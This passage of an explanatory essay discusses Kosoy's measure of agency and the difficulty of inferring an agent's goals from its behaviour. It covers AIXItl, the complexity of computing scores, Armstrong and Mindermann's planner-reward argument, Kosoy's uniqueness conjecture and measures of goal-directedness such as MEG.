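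Kt was used to measure intelligence long before Kosoy's definition. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes the C-test from the 1990s, which consists of letter series graded by their Kt. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. However, specialised programs could also do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took as a sign that the C-test measures only part of intelligence.

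AIXItl, Marcus Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on computation, applies a similar search to whole policies. It considers programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps before each action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the utility it will bring. AIXItl first searches through proofs and keeps only programs that provably never overestimate this utility. Before each action, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

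This takes about 2ˡ × t steps for each action, on top of the search for proofs. AIXItl still has a short description, which is why the commenter on ADAM expected powerful optimisers to get low scores. But for l = 10,000 and t = 2⁴⁰, a circuit that carries out the search has at least around 2^10,040 gates, which adds about 10,040 bits to C at 1 bit per doubling. Writing the circuit out adds about another 10,040 bits. AIXItl's C therefore grows in proportion to the length of the programs it can compete with, and its score can grow too.

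### The cost of computing the score

The password example showed how hard it is to evaluate the score by queries, at least in the worst case, which was one of Kosoy's questions. She also asked how hard it is given the policy's description as a program or automaton. Having the description makes evaluation possible in principle, but it can still be very hard.

Suppose that C counts the time needed to produce a circuit and that the penalty for a prior is its own C. A program can then compute the score of any finite automaton. It only has to consider pairs of a utility and a prior whose C values add up to no more than the policy's, since any others give a negative score, and there are finitely many such pairs. For each pair, it goes through the policies whose C is no higher than that of the policy being scored and compares their expected utilities exactly by solving linear equations. The number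 of candidates can grow exponentially with the policy's C. Solving the equations can be even harder, because a circuit with m gates can have on the order of 2ᵐ states if memory doesn't add to C.

A variant of the password example suggests that no method of estimating the score is fast in general. Suppose a factoring policy first reads a 300-bit number and uses its bits as the values of the 300 variables in a formula, which anyone can read in the policy's code. If the formula is true for those values, the policy factors every product it sees afterwards. Otherwise, it always answers with zeros. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the policy scores about zero. If it is satisfiable, one can interpret the policy as an agent that expects a particular satisfying number, which lowers the score by about 300 bits out of several thousand, assuming factoring is as hard as it seems. So any method that can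 distinguish a score near zero from a high one can also decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

Computing C is itself a computational problem, and the closest well-studied one is deciding whether a string's Kt is at most a given number. *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP* (Liu and Pass, 2023) explains that this problem doesn't seem to be in NP. For example, if a 100-bit program outputs a 1,000-bit string after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the string's Kt is at most 200, but checking this by running the program would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Eric Allender and colleagues proved that polynomial-size circuits can solve the problem only if they can solve every problem in EXP.

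The assumption needed to make Kt hard to compute on average depends on what kind of mistakes are acceptable. Liu and Pass prove that Kt is hard on average for programs that may err exactly if there are functions that are one-way for infinitely many input sizes, a slightly weaker requirement than the usual one. It is hard on average for errorless programs exactly if EXP differs from BPP, the class of problems that fast coin-tossing programs can solve with a small chance of error. Most theorists believe that these classes differ. Proving that the second kind of hardness implies the first would be very difficult, because it would also prove P ≠ NP.

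C also counts gates, and finding small circuits is difficult for similar reasons. *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (2017) considers the case where the input is a complete table of the circuit's required outputs. Deciding whether a circuit of a given size exists is then in NP, but it was not known to be in P or to be NP-complete. A fast method would also make integer factoring fast. For a policy, the complete table is usually far too large to write down, so the input has to be another circuit.

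Impagliazzo discusses this version as a problem in chip design. If P = NP, one can build a fast test for whether two circuits do the same thing, then use it to search for the smallest equivalent circuit. In Heuristica this might not work, because the test would be reliable for most circuits, but the search also depends on it being reliable for circuits that are as small as possible, and these might be the rare cases where it fails.

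### Producing a policy with a given score

Kosoy also asked how much computation it takes to produce a policy with a given score. The score can't exceed C, which gives a lower limit. Suppose that each doubling of gates or steps adds 1 bit to C and that space adds nothing. A circuit can't have more gates than the number of steps it took to write, so a program of ℓ bits that produces a policy with score g must run for at least 2^((g − ℓ)/2) steps. Getting a score of 1,200 from a 1,000-bit program takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The year of training in the chess example took 2⁷⁵ steps, so under these assumptions it could raise the score to at most 150 bits above the length of the training code.

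If the penalty for a prior is its own C, some policies provably have arbitrarily high scores, even without assuming that any problem is hard. The counting policy for endless play with the lever box, which no finite automaton can match, then has an infinite score, although it only counts. A finite automaton that counts up to a large enough limit can reach any score, but the score grows very slowly with the size of the counter, because both gates and steps enter C as logarithms. At 1 bit per doubling of either, adding 100 bits to the score would take a counter with at least about 2⁵⁰ bits of memory.

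## Inferring the goal from the behaviour

To compute one of Kosoy's scores, an observer has to find the utility function and the beliefs that best explain a policy. Kosoy hopes that an AI system could learn a person's goals this way and then pursue them better than the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't work out what people want by favouring simple explanations of their behaviour, because simplicity can't separate their wishes from their mistakes.

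### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour using a reward and a planner. A reward gives each state and action a number between −1 and 1. A planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and bias. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces the policy the person follows. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, to set aside the problem of limited data.

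In the lever box that wears out, pressing left always lights a fresh box and pressing right lights it half the time, but only pressing left can wear the box out. Pressing right repairs a worn box. Suppose a person always presses left, even when the box is worn. She may want light but consider only the next press. Left is the better choice when the box is fresh, and neither lever gives light immediately when it is worn, so she has no reason to switch.

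Or she may want the lamp dark and plan carefully. Pressing left in a fresh box causes one flash but has a 50% chance of putting the lamp out permanently. With a discount factor of 0.9, she expects a discounted total of 1.8 flashes by pressing left, compared with 5 if she always pressed right. Her behaviour in this box therefore fits two exactly opposite rewards.

Watching her with a box that never wore out would help here, because she would press left if she were short-sighted and wanted light, and right if she were patient and wanted darkness. But watching her in more situations doesn't work in general. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces the policy from the reward, such as one that ignores the reward. A planner determines what a person would do with every possible reward, and her behaviour shows only what her planner does with the reward she has.

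So without assumptions about the planner, an observer can't rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much this matters to someone trying to help. A policy's regret for a given reward is how far it falls short of the best policy for that reward. Every policy the helper could follow has, for some reward, at least half the largest regret that any policy has for any reward.

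A related difficulty came up in a forum discussion about measuring intelligence. One contributor proposed that an intelligent agent is a system that can steer towards a wide range of goals. Another asked whether a machine that only makes paperclips can steer towards a world without them. If its goal were a separate module that somebody could replace, the rest of the machine could steer towards such a world, although the machine as a whole never would. An observer who could replace the goal would see what the planner does with several rewards, but nobody can do this with a person.

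### The simplest pairs

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its description complexity, and they find three pairs that are nearly as simple as any but tell a helper nothing:

- an indifferent planner, which produces the person's policy π whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero everywhere
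- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else

Applying the planner to the reward gives π, so every compatible pair contains a description of π and can't be much shorter than the shortest one. Each of these three pairs adds only a few lines to that shortest description, so their lengths are all within a constant of the shortest compatible pair's.

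The proof needs a programming language in which operations such as "take the maximum" and "reverse the sign" are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language reasonable. They concede that somebody could design a language in which the pair we want has a one-symbol description and every other pair has an extremely long one, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

A planner also has a negative, which treats each reward as the original planner would treat the opposite reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes only a few extra bits. So whatever a person wants, there is a planner-reward pair of about the same complexity that also fits her behaviour, in which she wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

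Counting computing time doesn't help much. The indifferent planner takes as long as π itself. The greedy planner looks slower because it has to run π once for every action it evaluates. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid these repeated runs by letting the planner read the reward's source code. If the planner detects a wrapper around π, it runs π once and copies the answer.

They also reject penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, because zero is the simplest possible reward and the greedy planner is about the simplest possible planner. Others had suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but a pair can meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest.

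### Whether the intended pair is more complex

These results don't yet show that Occam's razor fails, because the pair that people would consider reasonable could be just as short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer, but they state this as a conjecture.

Their main argument is that a reasonable pair contains information that the three degenerate pairs lack. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods. A reasonable pair must specify how strong this bias is for each person and each product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. One can use the pair to calculate how much worse each decision is than the best one. For the degenerate pairs, this difference is the same at every step, so they contain no information about the bias.

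People also disagree about what is irrational. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can affect what people report about their own values. A complete account of somebody's biases would therefore partly reflect who wrote it and when. People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for separating goals from errors.

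Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply these assumptions. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of them.

An appendix gives an example where looking inside the agent could help identify its goal. Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls with a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. If she judges by the odds, she expects to win, so her call means she wants the money. If she judges by Bob's confident manner, she expects to lose, so her call means she wants to flatter him by letting him win. We could tell from her program which estimate she uses. But the parts of a brain have no names, and even in a program this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest.

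### A reply and an answer

A reply on LessWrong argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning would also refute Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions, and these explanations have degenerate versions too. One version starts with an empty void and has a law that lists everything that happens. Another puts that list in the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest description of the events, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

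The reply then questioned each argument for the conjecture. The intended pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, since human behaviour is complex too. The intended pair contains more information than the behaviour alone, but so does any program that produces the behaviour, including the shortest. The long search for an account of human rationality resembles physics, which is also unfinished. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour applies her planner to her reward, the degenerate pairs are slightly longer than the intended pair because they have to contain that program.

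Armstrong answered that the two cases differ. Physicists want to predict events, including those in experiments that nobody runs, and with unlimited data and computing power they could do so. But someone who could predict everything a person would do would still have to decide which actions were mistakes. Two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong expected other pairs, almost as degenerate, to take their place. An observer who excluded all of those would in effect have specified the right pair by hand.

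Armstrong also compared the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two images has to be larger than one that unpacks into only the first, unless the second image follows easily from the first. The intended pair has to produce both the person's behaviour and a complete record of her biases. He allowed that a simple way to derive the biases from the behaviour could exist, but he took the failure to find one as evidence against it.

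The disagreement seems to depend on whether the shortest program for human behaviour contains a goal and a planner as separate parts. This is plausible for an ideal agent like the one in the collapse proof, whose policy may have no shorter description than "the best policy for U and ζ". For people, it is an open question about the brain. Another commenter would have been astonished if a reward in people's heads drove everything they did. Even the person who wrote the reply suspected that Occam's razor would fail in the end. A good theory of the brain might have many parts, and people would have to argue about which to call goals.

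The formal result about the negated pair is weaker than it sounds, because comparable complexity doesn't mean comparable probability. Suppose that reversing the planner and the reward takes 20 extra bits. A prior that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit then makes the negated pair about a million times less likely than the original. However, a change of programming language can easily shift the pairs' lengths by more than 20 bits, and in some languages the negated pair would be shorter.

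### Choosing the largest gap

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy simplifies the problem by fixing the agent's beliefs as a Solomonoff prior. She then chooses the utility function whose length is furthest below that of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, rather than the one that gives the shortest interpretation.

Suppose π takes 10,000 bits to describe, the intended goal takes 3,000, and no simpler policy pursues this goal as well as π does. With made-up but plausible lengths for the pairs, the two methods compare as follows.

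| Interpretation | Length of the pair | Kosoy's difference |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 10,050 | about 0 |
| Greedy planner, reward for doing what π does | 10,100 | about 0 |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for doing what π does | 10,110 | about −10,000 |
| Fairly rational planner, intended goal | 12,000 | 7,000 |
| The same planner and goal, both negated | 12,020 | about −3,000 |

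Kosoy's method selects the intended goal, whereas Occam's razor selects the indifferent planner. Every policy does equally well under a zero reward, so a one-line policy is enough. The reward for copying π is about as long as π itself, like the contrived utilities discussed earlier. The policy π scores very badly under the two negated rewards, so a one-line policy can do at least as well, and the difference is negative.

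Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to penalising only the reward doesn't apply to this method. It would apply if the method subtracted the length of the utility from the length of π itself, because the zero reward would then have the largest difference, almost 10,000.

But her method doesn't refute their claim either. It has no term for the planner because it assumes that an agent acts well given its own goals and beliefs. This assumption rules out a person who wants the opposite of everything she works for. It is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since no observation supports it over its negation.

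Kosoy defends the assumption that people are roughly rational agents. She argues that whether an AI system is good or safe depends on somebody's values, so the question makes sense only in a model where people have values. She compares this model to the sun's centre of mass, a concept astronomers can use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. People may have preferences that change over time, or consist of several agents, but Kosoy would extend the model to such cases only after the simple version is well understood and clearly inadequate.

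### A mistake or a preference

Even if we grant the assumption, her method doesn't always separate wishes from errors. Suppose the agent that factors products of 64-bit primes has one quirk. It answers with zeros whenever the product ends in 7, which happens about a quarter of the time. There are at least three ways to interpret this:

- It wants to factor every product, and the zeros are mistakes.
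- It wants zeros for products that end in 7 and factors for the rest.
- It wants to factor every product but believes that none of them end in 7.

In the earlier example, a goal of 5,500 bits and a factoring policy of 17,700 bits allowed a score of up to 12,200. If the zeros are mistakes, a rival policy only has to be right three-quarters of the time. It can skip part of the search, but this reduces the computation by well under a factor of two, saving less than about 100 bits. If the zeros are deliberate, checking the last digit adds perhaps 50 bits to the goal and about as much to any policy that achieves it. If the agent has a false belief, describing it takes a similar number of bits.

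All three interpretations therefore score within about 100 bits of one another. All three imply that the agent factors numbers, which is most of what an observer would want to know. But the scores give almost no guidance to a helper who has to respond to the next product ending in 7. The method slightly favours the interpretation that the agent wants zeros, because a policy that achieves its goal perfectly is harder to match than one that makes mistakes.

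### The uniqueness conjecture

Kosoy expects the goal to be clearest when the score is very high. She writes that there is no standard way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, but that the goal inferred from a highly agentic policy should not depend much on the programming language. She therefore considers the extreme case, a policy that has an infinite score and is optimal for some computable utility function, and asks whether that utility function is unique.

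The inferred utility can't be unique, because doubling a utility or adding a constant to it never affects an agent's choices. Using utilities of whole histories removes some other ambiguity. Suppose we are unsure whether an agent repairs worn lever boxes because it enjoys repairs or because it wants light later. We could add a reward of 0.45 for each repair, subtract 0.5 whenever the box wears out, and subtract 0.05 for each step that it stays fresh. With a discount factor of 0.9, these changes add up to −0.5 over every endless history that starts with a fresh box, so the two utilities differ only by a constant even though their step-by-step rewards differ.

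Kosoy also allowed for small changes in reward that happen only a few times and may not affect the best policy. She called two utilities locally equivalent if every infinite history has a finite beginning such that, across all histories that share it, one utility equals α times the other plus β. The number α must be positive, and both numbers can depend on the beginning. She conjectured that if the same policy is optimal for two computable utilities under the Solomonoff prior, then the utilities are locally equivalent.

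A commenter, frank r, asked whether this was too strict, since squaring a utility between 0 and 1 doesn't change which history is best and so might not change the agent's behaviour. Kosoy answered that squaring changes expected values. For example, an agent might have to choose between a certain utility of 0.5 and a coin toss for 0.9 or 0. The coin toss is worth 0.45 on average, so the agent declines it. After squaring, the certain option is worth 0.25 and the coin toss 0.405, so the agent accepts the toss.

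The same commenter also asked about changing the utility far from the agent's actual behaviour. A program that plays Go perfectly would make the same moves if some strange position it never reaches were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that this made the conjecture as stated "obviously false". If the best policy starts by pressing left, it stays optimal when the utility of every history that starts with a press on the right is set to 0, because the change only makes the alternative worse. The new utility is constant across those histories and the old one is not, so no α and β can turn the new one into the old one.

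She suggested four possible repairs:

1. Let the utility depend only on what the agent observes, and not on its actions.
2. Use instrumental rewards, which depend on how the agent's future observations would respond to its future actions.
3. Compare the two utilities only on histories that the policy can lead to. This may not be enough for a system that has to improve on the policy.
4. Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take. It is unclear how to extend this to policies with finite scores.

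Another commenter argued that the first repair fails too. Suppose the lamp starts lit and utility depends only on k, the number of times in a row the agent sees it lit before it first goes dark. One utility function is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, and the other is 1 − 3⁻ᵏ.

| Lit in a row | 1 − 2⁻ᵏ | 1 − 3⁻ᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.963 |
| 10 | 0.99902 | 0.99998 |
| for ever | 1 | 1 |

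The second utility approaches 1 faster than the first as the run gets longer. After one lit lamp, the first utility is 1.5 times as far from 1 as the second, and after ten it is about 58 times as far. This ratio keeps growing, so no single α fits all long runs, and the utilities are not locally equivalent near the history in which the lamp stays lit forever.

Yet "always press left" can be optimal for both utilities. This happens, for example, on a machine whose prior gives probability 3/4 to a box where the left lever lights the lamp and the right lever doesn't. Under one utility, after n lit lamps, pressing left falls short of the maximum of 1 by at most 5/8 × 2⁻ⁿ on average, while pressing right falls short by at least 3/4 × 2⁻ⁿ. Under the other, these bounds are 1/2 × 3⁻ⁿ and 3/4 × 3⁻ⁿ, so pressing left is better in both cases.

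But "always press left" is a very simple policy with a score near zero, and Kosoy was interested in policies with infinite scores. The commenter suspected that the problem would remain for those but had difficulty constructing an example. The betting game, whose best policy no program can compute, seems a natural place to look for one. If utility depends on how many bets in a row the agent gets right, a policy that always maximises the chance of extending the run could be best for both formulas. One would still have to show that the other environments in the prior never change which bet is better.

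The agent in this example never has to choose between a certain run of medium length and a gamble between a short run and a long one. Such choices would distinguish the two utilities, just as the coin toss distinguished a utility from its square. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this kind of ambiguity disappears if an observer can watch an optimal agent in a class of environments that covers all possible dynamics. The Solomonoff prior contains every computable environment, but the agent averages over them and makes one choice after each history. A repaired conjecture would have to guarantee that these choices involve enough different gambles.

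The problem gets harder if the observer has to infer beliefs as well. An agent may bet on "lit" because it considers it twice as likely as "dark" and values both wins equally. Or it may consider them equally likely and value a win on "lit" twice as much. Expected utility depends only on probability multiplied by utility, so the agent's choices are the same in both cases. Kosoy suggests trying to infer only this product.

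### Agents that can still be improved

Kosoy's intended application is "superimitation", in which an AI system receives a person's policy and pursues the same goals significantly better. Even if a repaired version of her conjecture were true, it would not be enough for this. She presumes that one can infer a utility exactly only in the limit of infinite scores, where the original agent is already optimal and the AI system could not do better. At any finite score, errors in the inferred goal may cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

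The factoring agent with the quirk shows how this could happen. If the zeros are mistakes, a better agent would factor the remaining quarter of the products, but if the zeros are deliberate, factoring those products would spoil cases that the original agent handled correctly. An agent can be improved only where it falls short, and its behaviour there is the worst evidence of its goal.

Kosoy's answer is to give the imitator an advantage that doesn't depend on the original's mistakes. She prefers faster computers, which would let the imitator run computations that the original couldn't. Extra actions or observations are another option, but with these, an observation that looks like a person enjoying herself might not involve a person at all. Kosoy also thinks that a system whose only advantage was better inputs and outputs would be uncompetitive. In her planned mathematical analysis, both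 agents would approach the ideal and the imitator would do so faster, but there is no theorem yet.

### Measures that researchers have computed

Nobody can compute ADAM, and the version that counts computing time takes far too long to evaluate for interesting policies. Researchers have instead run measures that replace description complexity with something easier to compute.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by assuming that it chooses uniformly at random. To allow for different levels of competence, MacDermott and colleagues take, for each achievable expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it. MEG uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best.

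In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid and sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability. Utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives this a probability of 0.8. They calculate a MEG of 0.19 nats (0.28 bits) for this mouse and 0.69 nats (1 bit) for one that always gets the cheese.

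| What the mouse does | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 |
| Always runs away from the cheese | 1 |

Doubling the utility or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG. An established method, which plugs the utility into a fixed formula for noisy choice, lacks this property. In the mouse example, doubling the utility changes that method's measure of predictive accuracy from −0.13 to −0.018, so the same mouse seems more goal-directed. MEG is zero for any utility that the system can't affect.

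The last row of the table is the negated-reward problem again. MEG gives a goal and its opposite the same value, because both predict the behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the measure negative when a system does worse than chance could fix this. That would add an assumption much like Kosoy's.

MEG can miss a goal when an agent makes systematic errors. The mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, just like a mouse that chooses at random, so MEG provides no evidence that it wants cheese. But it might want cheese very much and be unable to turn right. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same criticism of methods that treat all human error as noise, since repeating the same mistake biases the inference.

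MEG has two clear advantages over Kosoy's scores. Researchers can estimate it from recorded behaviour without knowing the complete policy, and a policy that chooses uniformly at random provably scores zero. But MEG doesn't account for how hard a goal is to achieve. A thermostat that correctly decides a thousand times whether to switch on or off can score 1,000 bits. The factoring policy scores about 127 bits for each answer, because it chooses among 2¹²⁸ pairs of numbers, two of which are right. On Kosoy's measure, the thermostat would score close to zero and the factoring policy probably thousands of bits.

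MEG also has no penalty for complicated goals. If the observer doesn't know the utility, MacDermott and colleagues search a chosen class of utilities for the one that best predicts the behaviour. If the class included a reward for doing exactly what the policy does, any policy that never randomises would get the maximum MEG. The class therefore has to be chosen to exclude such rewards, whereas Kosoy's definition penalises complicated goals by subtracting K(U).

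Orseau and colleagues' *Agents and Devices* penalises complex goals by using a prior that favours simple ones. MacDermott and colleagues describe the method as assuming that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal and occasionally a random one. The odds of about 900 to one that the triangle heading for the magenta balloon was an agent amount to roughly 10 bits of evidence. This evidence accumulates as an observer watches, so it measures confidence that a system has a goal more than how much the goal explains. Inferring the triangle's goal was also much easier than inferring a person's would be, because there were only four balloons to choose from.

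Xu and Rivera compare how often a policy is optimal for random sparse rewards with how often it would be drawn at random, without identifying a particular goal. With ten states and four actions, a policy that is optimal for one reward in a thousand has a ratio of 1,049, which is also about 10 bits out of a possible 20. The measure is easy to estimate in small environments because it averages over goals, whereas Kosoy's uses the best one. But a policy that is optimal for only a single unusual goal gets a low ratio, because that goal is hardly ever drawn.

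### Dependence on a frame

Each of these measures requires the observer to make a choice, such as a class of utilities, a prior or a reference machine. In 2025, David Abel and colleagues argued that this choice is unavoidable because one can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. Kosoy's claim that changing the reference machine changes ADAM by at most a constant looks like a counterexample.

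The effect of the observer's programming language is sure to be negligible only for scores that are infinite or grow without limit. If translating between two observers' languages takes up to 5,000 bits, their scores for the same policy can differ by up to 10,000. They would agree that a policy scoring a million is highly goal-directed, but they might disagree completely about the factoring policy, whose score is at most 12,200. For most programs, the difference between two ordinary languages is probably much smaller than this bound, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

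When the beliefs are fixed in advance, as in Kosoy's simplified method for inferring goals, even this guarantee holds only for the machine that measures the length of policies and utilities. It doesn't extend to the machine that defines the agent's prior, because changing that machine changes what the agent believes.

A more serious problem is that the same machine can get very different scores depending on where we draw its boundary. Suppose the factoring machine consists of two boxes joined by a wire, where the first does the factoring and the second passes on the answer. If we draw the boundary around both, the policy turns products into factors and may score thousands of bits. If we draw it around the second box alone, the first box becomes part of the environment and the policy only copies its input, so the score is about zero. The constant in Kosoy's claim doesn't limit this difference,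 because the claim takes the actions and observations as given.

Kosoy raises the same question about people. A person's observations could be the light that reaches the retina or the electrical signals at the edge of the cortex, and an inner monologue might count as an action. Kosoy plans to look for agents among the computations that the universe runs, which would make the boundary part of the answer, as ADAM already does with beliefs. The definition would still contain a reference machine and a constant, so Abel and colleagues' claim would still hold for any system with a finite score, including every person and every machine anyone could build.
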